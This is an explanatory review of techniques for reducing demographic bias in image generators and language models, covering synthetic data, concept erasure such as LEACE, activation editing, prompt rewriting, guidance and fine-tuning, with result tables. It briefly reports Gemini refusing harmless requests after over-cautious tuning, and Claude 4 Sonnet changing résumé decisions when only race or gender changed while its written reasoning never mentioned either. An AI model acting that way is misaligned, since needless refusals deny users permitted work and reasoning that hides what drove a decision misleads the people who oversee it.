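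The researchers report similar benefits for skin tone, but they didn't test combinations of gender and skin tone. Even with all the quality checks, human raters chose the same skin-tone class for the painted person and the original in only 29% of cases, so a developer who balances gender this way could change the mix of skin tones without noticing. The researchers experimented with recognition and captioning models but didn't pretrain a CLIP model on painted images.

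### Training image generators on synthetic people

Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) generated entire pictures instead in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*. The team, from the image and video generation company Runway, combined 57 ethnicities, 170 professions and several ages and genders into about 89,000 prompts and used Stable Diffusion XL to generate a picture for each. They then trained that model and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on the pictures.

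Esposito and colleagues report improvements of 97.7% for gender and 150% for skin tone. These are increases in a ratio, not in the number of women or dark-skinned people:

ratio = share of images showing the less common group ÷ share showing the favoured group

A ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of bias, under a rule borrowed from discrimination testing. The table gives results for prompts that mentioned neither gender nor ethnicity. "Labelled" means that the captions in the extra training stated both.

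| Model | Women | Women-to-men ratio | Light / medium / dark skin | Dark-to-light ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, original | 31% | 0.45 | 81 / 2 / 18% | 0.22 |
| 1.5, labelled | 47% | 0.89 | 57 / 12 / 32% | 0.55 |
| 1.5, unlabelled | 61% | 1.57 | 61 / 21 / 18% | 0.29 |
| XL, original | 32% | 0.46 | 91 / 1 / 8% | 0.08 |
| XL, labelled | 31% | 0.45 | 85 / 2 / 14% | 0.16 |
| XL, unlabelled | 38% | 0.61 | 74 / 14 / 12% | 0.16 |

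The 97.7% is the rise from 0.45 to 0.89 and the 150% is the rise from 0.22 to 0.55, both for the labelled version of 1.5. Its gender balance was nearly equal, but its ratio for dark skin was still well below 0.8. The gains for XL were much smaller. The ratio of 1.57 also shows a weakness of the rule, which checks only one direction. The same images had 0.64 men per woman, so they would fail if men were the group at risk.

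The mix of training pictures mattered more than their number. Trained on 35,600 pictures divided equally between light, medium and dark skin, version 1.5 generated people of whom 39% had light skin, 26% medium and 34% dark, a dark-to-light ratio of 0.85. When it was trained on 11,900 pictures of only dark-skinned people, 81% of the people it generated had dark skin.

The skin-tone results are much less certain than the gender results. BLIP-2 classified the people in the generated images, and in a check against 750 hand-labelled pictures it was right about gender 99.9% of the time but about skin tone only 63.4%. BLIP-2 also selected the training pictures for the test of different mixes, so the generator may partly have learned to reproduce its mistakes. The figures are totals over 340 prompts, so they measure representation bias and give little information about association bias.

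### The cost of new photographs

New photographs of under-represented people would avoid the errors of generated ones. At Sony's price per image for FHIBE, a dataset the size of LAION-400M would cost about $4.3 billion, while 100,000 pictures of the rarest combinations, such as dark-skinned female engineers, would cost about $1.1 million. But if most photographs of such engineers came from one project, a model might learn to use that project's cameras and settings as a cue, much as Hirota's models learned traces of editing.

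Methods that require fewer resources raise problems of consent. Hirota and colleagues object to changing the appearance of real people without permission, so they replace the whole person. Rebalancing web images does not alter the pictures, but someone still has to label the gender or skin tone of millions of people who never agreed to it.

Rebalancing and further training are also hard for outsiders to apply to closed image generators, because they require access to the training data or the model's parameters (*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, 2026).

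## Removing demographic information from a trained model's representations

A developer who can't change a trained model's training data can still edit the numbers the model computes. Researchers first edited the embeddings of single words, and now also edit activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Most experiments concern gender, several also cover race, and hardly any measure skin tone.

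### Subtracting a gender direction

The basic edit is called projection. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose the embedding for "he" is (5, 1) and the embedding for "she" is (1, 4).

1. Subtract "she" from "he" to get a gender direction, (4, −3). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, g = (0.8, −0.6).
2. Calculate how far each word lies along that direction. For "engineer" at (4, 2), this is 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 2.
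3. Subtract that amount of the direction from the word: (4, 2) − 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.4, 3.2).

In general:

edited w = w − (w · g) g

The edited words all lie on one line at right angles to g, so a single number gives each word's position.

| Word | Embedding | Gender component | Edited embedding | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (4, 2) | 2 | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 |
| mechanic | (3.8, 3.4) | 1 | (3, 4) | 5 |
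| nurse | (1, 3) | −1 | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 |
| receptionist | (−0.4, 2.8) | −2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced this method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), named after an analogy that their word embeddings produced. They combined ten word pairs, such as "he" and "she," into one gender direction and removed it from every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen." They then adjusted dozens of gendered pairs so that each neutral word was equally close to both words in a pair.

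Editing the embeddings made their analogies less stereotyped. Before the edit, "midwife is to doctor" received ten votes as biased and "sewing is to carpentry" received nine. Afterwards, the worst were "hostess is to bartender" with eight and "ballerina is to dancer" with seven. Further down the list, analogies from the edited embeddings received only two or three votes, while some from the original embeddings still received seven.

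### What projection leaves behind

The gender components in the table are gone, but the two words that leaned male are now at 4 and 5 and the two that leaned female are at 2 and 3, so a cut-off at 3.5 separates the two pairs perfectly. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that real embeddings have the same problem. After projection, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

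Researchers tested word embeddings that had been edited to remove gender information. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male before the edit and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and had software sort the edited embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the leaning of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3% before the edit. A different method, which trains new embeddings with most of the gender information in one number and then deletes that number, did worse on this test, with the classifier right 96.5% of the time.

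Some of the gender information they recovered is part of the words' meaning. Their "neutral" words included "mums" and "breastfeeding", and an embedding with no gender information for those words would be a poor one. Their test on occupations mostly avoids this problem. After the edit, occupations that had originally leaned more male still tended to have more male-leaning words among their neighbours (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.75 before the edit).

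Gonen and Goldberg argue that these indirect links matter more than a word's distance from "he" or "she". A program that screens résumés could learn to prefer one group of stereotyped words to another and so favour men, even if it never uses the gender direction. They didn't build such a program, so their results show that gender information survives but not how much harm it does.

### Repeated removal and LEACE

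*Null It Out* (2020), by a team that included Gonen and Goldberg, describes a well-known response called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP finds the direction to remove by training a linear classifier to predict gender, rather than by using word pairs. The classifier makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. INLP removes the direction the classifier relied on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until the classifiers do no better than chance.

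For an attribute with two groups, each round removes one dimension. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would find the cut-off at 3.5 and remove the line, leaving nothing to distinguish an engineer from a nurse. Real embeddings have more dimensions, but repeated removal still damages them.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changes words' nearest neighbours less. The projection removes the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. INLP scored better on the embedding association test, but according to the paper, the extra rounds probably don't remove subtler bias.

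In the example, the average of "engineer" and "mechanic" is (3.9, 2.7) and the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" is (0.3, 2.9). Removing the direction between those averages from the original embeddings leaves these positions:

| | engineer | mechanic | nurse | receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2.22 | 3.61 | 3.05 | 2.77 |

Both pairs now average about 2.91. When two groups have the same average embedding, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average error than a constant guess, under any of the convex error measures developers normally use to train one. The reverse also holds, so this protection requires equal averages.

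Belrose and colleagues' method, *LEACE* (2023), equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the embeddings, measured by the average squared distance that they move. It needs no repeated training, only this formula:

edited x = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ measures how the embedding's coordinates vary together. The formula subtracts μ from the embedding and rescales the result so that embeddings vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that lies along the difference between the groups, and the formula undoes the rescaling on that part and subtracts it from the original embedding.

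The guarantee doesn't cover more flexible classifiers. In the last table, the words that leaned female lie between the other two, so the rule "female if between 2.5 and 3.3" gets all four right. A neural network can learn rules like that. (So could the classifier that Gonen and Goldberg trained, which wasn't linear.)

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models, including CLIP, to hide facial attributes, then trained classifiers to recover them. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored 0.538–0.554, but small neural networks scored 0.863–0.903, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The attributes included smiling and high cheekbones, so these results are evidence about the method in general, not about gender or skin tone in particular.

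*Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this limit by using neural networks instead of INLP's linear classifiers to decide what to remove. But one classifier's failure to find gender doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail too. Gonen and Goldberg's objection therefore still holds for any developer who needs the information to be gone. LEACE overcomes it only for linear classifiers, and its guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the edit.

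### When the task is related to gender

Hiding gender can also remove information that a task needs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20% of the men and 5% of the women in a dataset are engineers. A score of 1 for engineers and 0 for everyone else averages 0.20 for men and 0.05 for women. LEACE makes the average of every linear score equal for men and women, so it must change this one. The simplest correction adds 0.15 to every woman's score, which makes the averages match. But a female engineer then scores 1.15 and a male engineer scores 1, so the edit has created a gender difference between people with the same job.

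He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever an attribute is correlated with the task. Any edit that equalises the groups' averages both overall and among people with the same task label also destroys the linear signal for the task.

One experiment measured how much hiding an attribute worsens diagnosis from chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the hidden attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a form the linear classifier couldn't use.

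A modified LEACE, which equalises the averages separately for patients with and without the diagnosis, kept the linear score at 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it hid the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE. The best attacks scored 0.767 after the modified version and 0.771 after the ordinary one. The modified version helped much less in the celebrity photographs, where most attributes were only weakly related to the task.

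A developer who knows the gender of each person in the data can use a more precise edit from the LEACE paper, which subtracts whatever that label predicts about the embedding. However, He and colleagues found that a very similar method made chest tubes easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than before the edit. The embeddings of patients with and without a tube differed partly because their diagnoses did, so subtracting the whole difference made patients stand out if they had a tube without the diagnosis or the diagnosis without a tube. Removing gender from an occupation classifier could make female mechanics stand out in the same way.

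### Hiring decisions in language models

The early results for whole language models were discouraging. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021), Meade and colleagues compared five methods, including counterfactual data augmentation, and found that debiasing tended to make models worse at predicting text. This decline also makes bias scores harder to interpret, because a model that chose at random between the paired sentences in the CrowS-Pairs bias benchmark would get the ideal score of 50.

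Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, instead tested decisions by having models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, with instructions not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias with simple prompts. When the researchers added details from a real employer's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, as in the Wharton audit. Gender gaps were generally smaller than race gaps.

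Adding details about Meta raised Mistral Small 24B's racial gap from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6–9 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

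The researchers then edited four open models, using a version of projection:

1. They ran each model on a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged its activations for each group, at every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a direction for race and another for gender. They divided each number by its usual spread so that a few large values wouldn't dominate.
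3. They found the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along each direction, u.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation, v, to that midpoint:

edited v = v − (v · u − b) u

In the two-dimensional example, "he" has a gender component of 3.4 and "she" has one of −1.6, so the midpoint is 0.9. "Engineer" would move from 2 to 0.9 instead of to zero. This matters because the model may never normally produce a value of zero. Setting the components to zero worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept by setting its component to zero is a special case of LEACE, but only if the activations have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in all directions.

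After the midpoint edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network, although the researchers had used more explicit signals to find the directions. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

This is some of the best evidence that editing a model's representations can change what it does, because the researchers measured the model's decisions and tested the edit on different data from the data they used to fit it. It also suggests that a developer doesn't always need to erase gender completely. Karvonen and Marks expect that an edited model may still associate nursing with women, and they aimed only to stop such associations from affecting its decisions. But the edit requires access to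 the model's activations, so they couldn't try it on the three commercial models. They also compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description.

### Prompt embeddings in image generators

An image generator turns the prompt into embeddings before drawing, so a developer can remove gender information from the embeddings without changing the rest of the model. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) does this for Stable Diffusion 3. It uses prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", to calculate a projection that keeps as much of the variation between prompts as possible while penalising differences between the groups. It then applies this projection to the embedding of each new prompt. Because the people in the pictures can then look like a blend of the groups, it also adds a random amount of the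 direction associated with a group back to the embedding.

The fairness score is 0 if everyone in the images belongs to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common. Higher scores are also better for prompt match and image quality.

| Version | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Prompt match | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Gender edited | 0.560 | – | 0.771 | 0.541 |
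| Race edited | – | 0.389 | 0.760 | 0.536 |
| Both edited | 0.537 | 0.320 | 0.753 | 0.544 |

With two groups, the score is twice the share of the less common one. For gender, this share rose from about 8% to 28%, a large improvement but far from an equal split. Counterfactual data augmentation, adapted to prompts, reached 0.547, so FairImagen's advantage over it is small. To edit gender and race together, the researchers treated each combination, such as "Asian woman", as a separate group. This worked less well for both attributes than editing each alone.

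Fu and colleagues also tested prompts in which they considered the gender fixed, such as "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". The edited model still drew mostly men, which they count as a success. That is reasonable for the Pope, but for the blacksmith it could mean that the edit failed to remove a stereotype.

In *LightFair* (NeurIPS 2025), Han, Xu and colleagues retrain the text encoder, which produces the prompt's embeddings. They had found that the more an occupation's embedding differed in its distance from pictures of men and pictures of women, the more skewed the generated images were. They therefore train a small set of added parameters until "CEO", for example, is equally far from the average pictures of a male and a female CEO. Other terms in the training objective keep the embedding close to its original meaning and the quality similar for each group.

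Han and colleagues use the original encoder for roughly the first quarter of the denoising steps and the retrained one for the rest. Stable Diffusion forms an image's broad layout first and details such as hair and facial features later. Switching earlier added irrelevant objects to some pictures, and switching much later had little effect because the person's features had already formed.

The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 for their method and for debias VL, an earlier technique by Chuang and colleagues that edits CLIP's text embeddings directly. A bias of 0 means the groups are equally common. The prompt match and quality scores come from the gender tests.

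| Version | Gender bias | Race bias | Prompt match | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.63 | 29.90 | 5.12 |
| debias VL | 0.43 | 0.49 | 28.20 | 3.53 |
| LightFair | 0.33 | 0.40 | 30.82 | 5.14 |

Directly editing the embeddings halved gender bias but made the pictures noticeably worse. LightFair reduced bias further with no loss on the two measures of image quality. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it lowered gender bias from 0.73 to 0.30 and race bias from 0.54 to 0.18.

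These figures come from fixed-form prompts such as "Photo portrait of a CEO, a person". With 30 occupation prompts taken from a web dataset, gender bias in version 1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48, and the results varied widely. For portraits of two people, version 2.1 improved from 0.65 to 0.54. Users' prompts are more like these than the fixed-form ones, so the main results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

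### Gender inside models that read images

Removing a gender direction doesn't necessarily make a model neutral. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four open assistants pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. When asked to describe the picture, three of the four almost never mentioned gender. When told to guess the gender, all four labeled 88–97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

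The researchers compared the models' activations for each part of the picture with the embeddings of gendered words. For occupations such as florist and hairdresser, the activations were closer to female words in the middle layers, but this difference faded or reversed before the model answered. For firefighters, they were closer to male words throughout. Clothing also had an effect, and a pink hat roughly halved the male association for construction workers.

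Projecting a gender direction out of the middle layers made the models answer "female" less often. The gender information had been counteracting a default of "male", so removing it increased the skew toward "male". Adding a female direction changed a "male" answer to "female", while adding a random direction of the same size didn't. A developer who measured only how well a classifier could recover gender would have wrongly concluded that the projection reduced the bias.

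Knowing which layer to edit is also hard. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked assistants questions such as "Is there a female doctor in the photo?", swapped the gender in the question, and copied activations from one version into the other, layer by layer. In most of the models, changes in the layers that process language affected the answers most.

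They then weakened six layers of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, to see whether the most sensitive layers were the best ones to edit. The correlation between a layer's sensitivity and the effect of weakening it was only 0.33. Weakening the second most sensitive layer changed the bias score by just 0.003, while weakening three less sensitive vision layers changed it by 0.16–0.18. Six layers in one model can't establish a general rule, but these results are a good reason not to choose a layer by sensitivity alone.

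The changes from the vision layers may not be real improvements either. A model that has become worse at recognising images may answer "no" to everything, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether theirs could still recognise what was in the pictures. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method that acts on attention, reports that some other debiasing methods cut assistants' accuracy at checking whether an object is in a picture from over 80% to about 50%.

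### Other attributes and further training

Each of these edits removes only the attributes that the developer has labelled, so projecting out gender leaves race in place. FairImagen and LightFair both use racial categories, so neither measures what happens to skin tone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues included skin tone in a small comparison. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, skin tone had an effect of 0.04 on their scale, compared with 0.37 for gender. In the related LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the effect of skin tone was 0.26. A developer would therefore need to find and test a skin-tone edit separately for each model.

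None of these experiments measured an edited model's bias after training it further. Marin-Llobet and colleagues warn that bias a model has learned not to express may return after such training, but they didn't test this. They found the same fading of female associations, in a milder form, in a version of one model from before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning neither created the problem nor removed it.

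How long an edit lasts probably depends on where the developer applies it. If the model stays fixed and the edit changes only its final embeddings, every classifier later trained on them uses the edited version. Further training of the model may shift its activations, and the stored gender direction may no longer match them. A developer could recalculate the direction for an edit like Karvonen and Marks's using only new averages. LightFair stores its correction in the text encoder's parameters, so further training of the encoder could overwrite it.

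## Changing outputs through prompts, guidance and further training

Developers can also change a model's outputs without trying to remove the underlying associations. They can add words to a prompt, steer an image while the model generates it, further train an image generator based on the mix of people in its pictures, or change how a language model chooses words. Most tests of these methods measure perceived gender and several measure race, but almost none measure skin tone.

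### Adding words to a request

Hidden prompt rewriting needs only the user's prompt:

1. Software checks whether the prompt asks for a person without stating gender or race.
2. It picks a word such as "female" or "Black" at random, with probabilities that the developer has set.
3. It adds the word and sends the longer prompt to the generator, usually without telling the user.

If a generator draws women in 10% of its pictures of "an engineer" and software adds "female" to a share r of the requests, the share of women becomes r + (1 − r) × 0.10. Reaching 50% requires r = 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 44% of requests. This assumes that the generator always draws a woman when the request includes "female".

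OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it had changed DALL·E 2, its image generator at the time, to show more varied people when a prompt such as "firefighter" gave no race or gender. It reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It gave no starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI said only that the change worked at the level of the whole system. Users then asked for a person holding a sign without saying what was on it, and some of the signs read "black" or "female". OpenAI's software had apparently added those words to the end of the prompt.

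A developer can instead add a general instruction about fairness. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) tested one such method, EntiGen, on Stable Diffusion 2.1. On a scale where 0 means that groups appear equally often, gender bias fell from 0.85 to 0.42, but race bias fell only from 0.63 to 0.55.

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, have a language model decide what to add. It lists the attributes that a prompt leaves open, such as gender, race and age, with the possible values of each. The software then draws a value and appends it, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". The paper derives this from the mathematics of guidance, but in practice it rewrites prompts. The developer can base the probabilities on workforce shares and flatten them with a "temperature", T:

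probability of a group = share^(1/T) ÷ sum of share^(1/T) over all groups

If 90% of the people in a job are men, T = 1 gives 90% men, T = 2 gives 75%, and a very high T gives close to 50%. The experiments used equal probabilities.

Without the method, 86% of 210 pictures of a "CEO" from Stable Diffusion 3.5 most resembled reference portraits of "White" or "Caucasian" men. When GPT-4o chose the attributes, the figure was 24%. The portraits had ethnic labels, so this test didn't measure skin tone. Twenty people also rated pictures of various occupations from 1 to 5. With the method, the average score for diversity rose from 2.79 to 3.92 and the score for quality hardly changed (3.97 and 3.96), but the score for matching the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79.

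The method can fail because of the language model's assumptions. When DeepSeek-V3 chose the attributes for "nurse", the five most common categories were all women and covered 94% of the pictures, about the same as before. It listed only one gender for 35 of 131 occupations, so the method could not balance gender for those occupations. For the prompt "inspiration", GPT-4o instead copied gender, race and age from the example in its instructions, and the resulting pictures no longer conveyed inspiration.

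### Gemini and historical accuracy

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and of the founders of the United States. Some results showed Black founders, and others showed Black and Asian people in German uniforms. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the failure in a post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but hadn't accounted for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people that August with a newer generator, Imagen 3.

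Raghavan wrote of "tuning" without saying whether this included hidden prompt rewriting, but any of the methods could make the same mistake if the developer applies one target to every prompt. To avoid Gemini's error, FairT2I, for example, would have to use different probabilities for "a German soldier in 1943" than for "a soldier".

Exempting historical prompts is only a partial solution, because the generator then uses its defaults. These defaults may reflect a stereotype rather than the historical record, as could be true of the medieval blacksmiths in Fu and colleagues' tests. The software must also detect historical prompts that contain no date.

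### Steering a picture while it forms

Guidance acts inside the generator. At each step, a diffusion model usually estimates the noise in the picture twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture fits the prompt better. Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) describe in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, adds a third term:

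noise estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt) + fairness term

The parameter s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The developer or user supplies a lookup table of biased concepts, each with descriptions of the groups and their target shares. When a listed concept such as "firefighter" appears in a prompt, the software picks a group at random according to those shares. It then steers the picture towards "female" and away from "male", or the reverse. Concepts missing from the table get no correction. Friedrich and colleagues also note that the attributes must be known and measurable, and that balancing several at once can make them interfere with each other.

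CLIP-guided denoising, the method that the 2026 study proposes, checks the picture as it develops:

1. The software makes a quick preview of each picture in a set and uses CLIP to rank the previews from most female to most male. It assigns "female" to the first half and "male" to the second.
2. Between 10% and 50% of the way through the denoising, it repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like.
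3. CLIP compares this estimate with "a male person", "a female person" and the original prompt.
4. The software adjusts the prompt's embedding so that the picture moves towards its assigned gender and still fits the prompt. A penalty keeps the adjustment small.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, gender bias fell from 0.85 to 0.26, and race bias across three groups fell from 0.63 to 0.15. The score for matching the prompt was 29.90 before correction, 30.08 after the gender correction and 29.49 after the race correction. Generating one picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2, and memory use nearly tripled.

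A standard measure of realism improved too, but it compares the pictures with FairFace, a collection of faces designed to be racially balanced. A more varied set of faces could score better without looking more realistic. The test of a second prompt wording is also doubtful, because its "before" figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 match the paper's figures for version 1.5 with the first wording on every measure, which suggests a copying error.

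*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) avoids the extra computation by calculating a correction once. It compares how the generator processes a neutral prompt and a gendered version of it during the first two denoising steps, then works out what change to the occupation word's embedding would make the neutral prompt behave like the gendered one. It averages this change over "CEO", "firefighter" and "driver", and adds it to the embeddings of other occupations in a chosen share of the pictures, or subtracts it to turn women into men.

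The bias score is the difference between the percentage of women and 50%, divided by 50. It fell from 0.883 to 0.050 for engineers and from 0.950 to 0.050 for nurses. The average match with the prompt across eight occupations stayed about the same (28.65 and 28.76). In a separate test on Stable Diffusion XL, the average share of the more common gender fell from 83% to 62%.

The method can overshoot because the developer has to choose how many pictures to change. About 81% of the doctors were men. Changing 38% of the pictures of men would have produced an even split, but the researchers aimed to change half, and the result was about 62% women. For hairdressers, the bias score rose from 0.317 to 0.417, most likely because the pictures went from a majority of women to a larger majority of men. Lee and Kim tested gender and age but not race or skin tone.

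### Fine-tuning on the mix in a batch

A single picture of a male engineer isn't evidence of bias, so a generator can't learn balance from one picture at a time. Shen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, train it on batches instead:

1. The generator makes a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face.
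2. The software gives each picture a target group, so that the batch as a whole matches the chosen distribution with as little change as possible.
3. Training moves each picture towards its target, while penalties keep the rest of its content close to the original.

If nine of ten pictures of "engineers" show men and the target is an even split, the software assigns "female" to the four men whose faces look least clearly male and leaves the other six pictures as they are. Shen and colleagues substantially reduced gender bias by training only five artificial words that the software adds to each prompt.

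The CLIP-guided denoising study compared this method with several others on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives results for six occupations. The prompt-match figures come from the gender tests, and the last column is the difference in prompt match between pictures of men and pictures of women.

| Method | Gender bias | Race bias | Prompt match | Gap in match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 0.54 | 29.31 | 1.90 |
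| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.50 | 28.79 | 3.25 |
| Added instruction (EntiGen) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 28.57 | 2.63 |
| Batch fine-tuning (Shen) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 29.34 | 2.31 |
| CLIP-guided denoising | 0.09 | 0.14 | 28.68 | 1.88 |

Fine-tuning removed about half of the gender bias and more of the race bias without weakening the average match, and it adds little or no time per picture. CLIP-guided denoising balanced the groups best but took nearly 12 times the computing time. Fair Diffusion's poor gender result is weaker evidence, because its developers didn't run the comparison and other settings might have worked better.

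Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters and reproduces the classifier's mistakes about gender or race. If developers fine-tune the generator itself, they also can't easily switch the change off for prompts about historical scenes. None of the figures in the table measures skin tone.

### Preferences and word choice in language models

Preference training is a common way to change how a chat model answers. For each prompt, the developer collects a better and a worse answer. For an ambiguous BBQ question, the better answer is "can't be determined" and the worse one names a person. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used version, minimises:

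loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])

Here p is the model's current probability of giving an answer, p₀ is that probability before this training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. A larger β makes the loss more sensitive to changes in these probabilities.

Preference training teaches a model only the preferences that its examples contain. Example pairs about openly prejudiced answers may not affect which job a character gets in a story. In Thaler and colleagues' tests, OLMo still produced stereotypical occupations after preference training.

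Changes to decoding, the step in which a model picks its next word, require no further training. An early method, Self-Debias, prompts the model for a deliberately biased answer as well as a normal one, then lowers the probability of words that the biased prompt makes more likely.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, instead combine the answers that an assistant would give if the person in a photograph belonged to different groups. They first use about 1,000 labelled photographs per group to find directions for gender and race in the assistant's image representations. For a new photograph of a man, the method works like this:

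1. It shifts the representation towards "woman" and leaves the photograph itself unchanged.
2. It runs the original and shifted versions side by side and finds the layer where their predictions for the next word differ most.
3. It combines the two predictions at that layer, considering only words that were already plausible for the original photograph.

Suppose the choice is between "nurse" and "doctor", and "nurse" has a probability of 60% in one version and 20% in the other. Combining the two versions with equal weights gives "nurse" a probability of about 38%.

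The main gender test covers ten pairs of occupations, such as CEO and executive secretary, and uses two versions of each picture that differ in the person's gender. Bias is the percentage-point change in the assistant's probabilities between versions.

| Assistant | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 | 7.9 | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 | 4.1 | 77.7% | 76.0% |
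| InternVL2 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 76.1% | 78.8% |

Many editing methods remove a gender direction from the image representation, but doing so lowered bias by less than one point in all three assistants. Self-Debias also reduced bias much less than the new method did. On a separate test of racial stereotypes, the new method reduced bias by 48% on average. LLaVA-1.5 had picked a Black person's photograph for the word "terrorist" 39% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split, and the new method lowered this to 29%. Accuracy on one test of general ability fell by an average of 0.9 points. The study used four racial categories and no skin-tone scale.

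In one published example, the bias score fell but a new problem appeared. For a picture of a legal secretary, an assistant gave the right job a probability of 94%, compared with 77% for the version with the other gender. After the shift, the figures were 76% and 82%. The gap had shrunk from 16 points to 7, but it had also changed direction, and the right answer had become less probable for the first picture. Xiao and colleagues also tuned the strength of the shift on part of each benchmark, whereas a developer of a general assistant would have to choose one strength for questions that no benchmark covers.

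### How a requested man or woman appears

Image audits usually count who appears, which is uninformative when a user has asked for "a woman engineer". In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) fixed the gender in the prompt and studied everything else in the picture. They tested four open generators (Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ) on 20 occupations, ranging from electrician (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdresser (92.1%).

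For each occupation they made pairs of pictures from the prompts "a man working as" and "a woman working as", starting both from the same random noise. The gender word was therefore the only cause of a difference within a pair. The audit, called POSE, then took these steps:

1. An assistant, Gemini 3.5 Flash, described the person's activity, gaze, expression, body, clothing, grooming, objects and position in the frame. Its instructions told it not to infer gender.
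2. Software grouped the phrases into 533–599 concepts per generator, such as "looking at camera". The researchers fixed this list before comparing men with women, so they couldn't pick concepts because of the gaps they produced.
3. The assistant answered yes or no for every concept in every picture.
4. The researchers subtracted the gap between men and women in portraits with no occupation, which left the part that the job had added.

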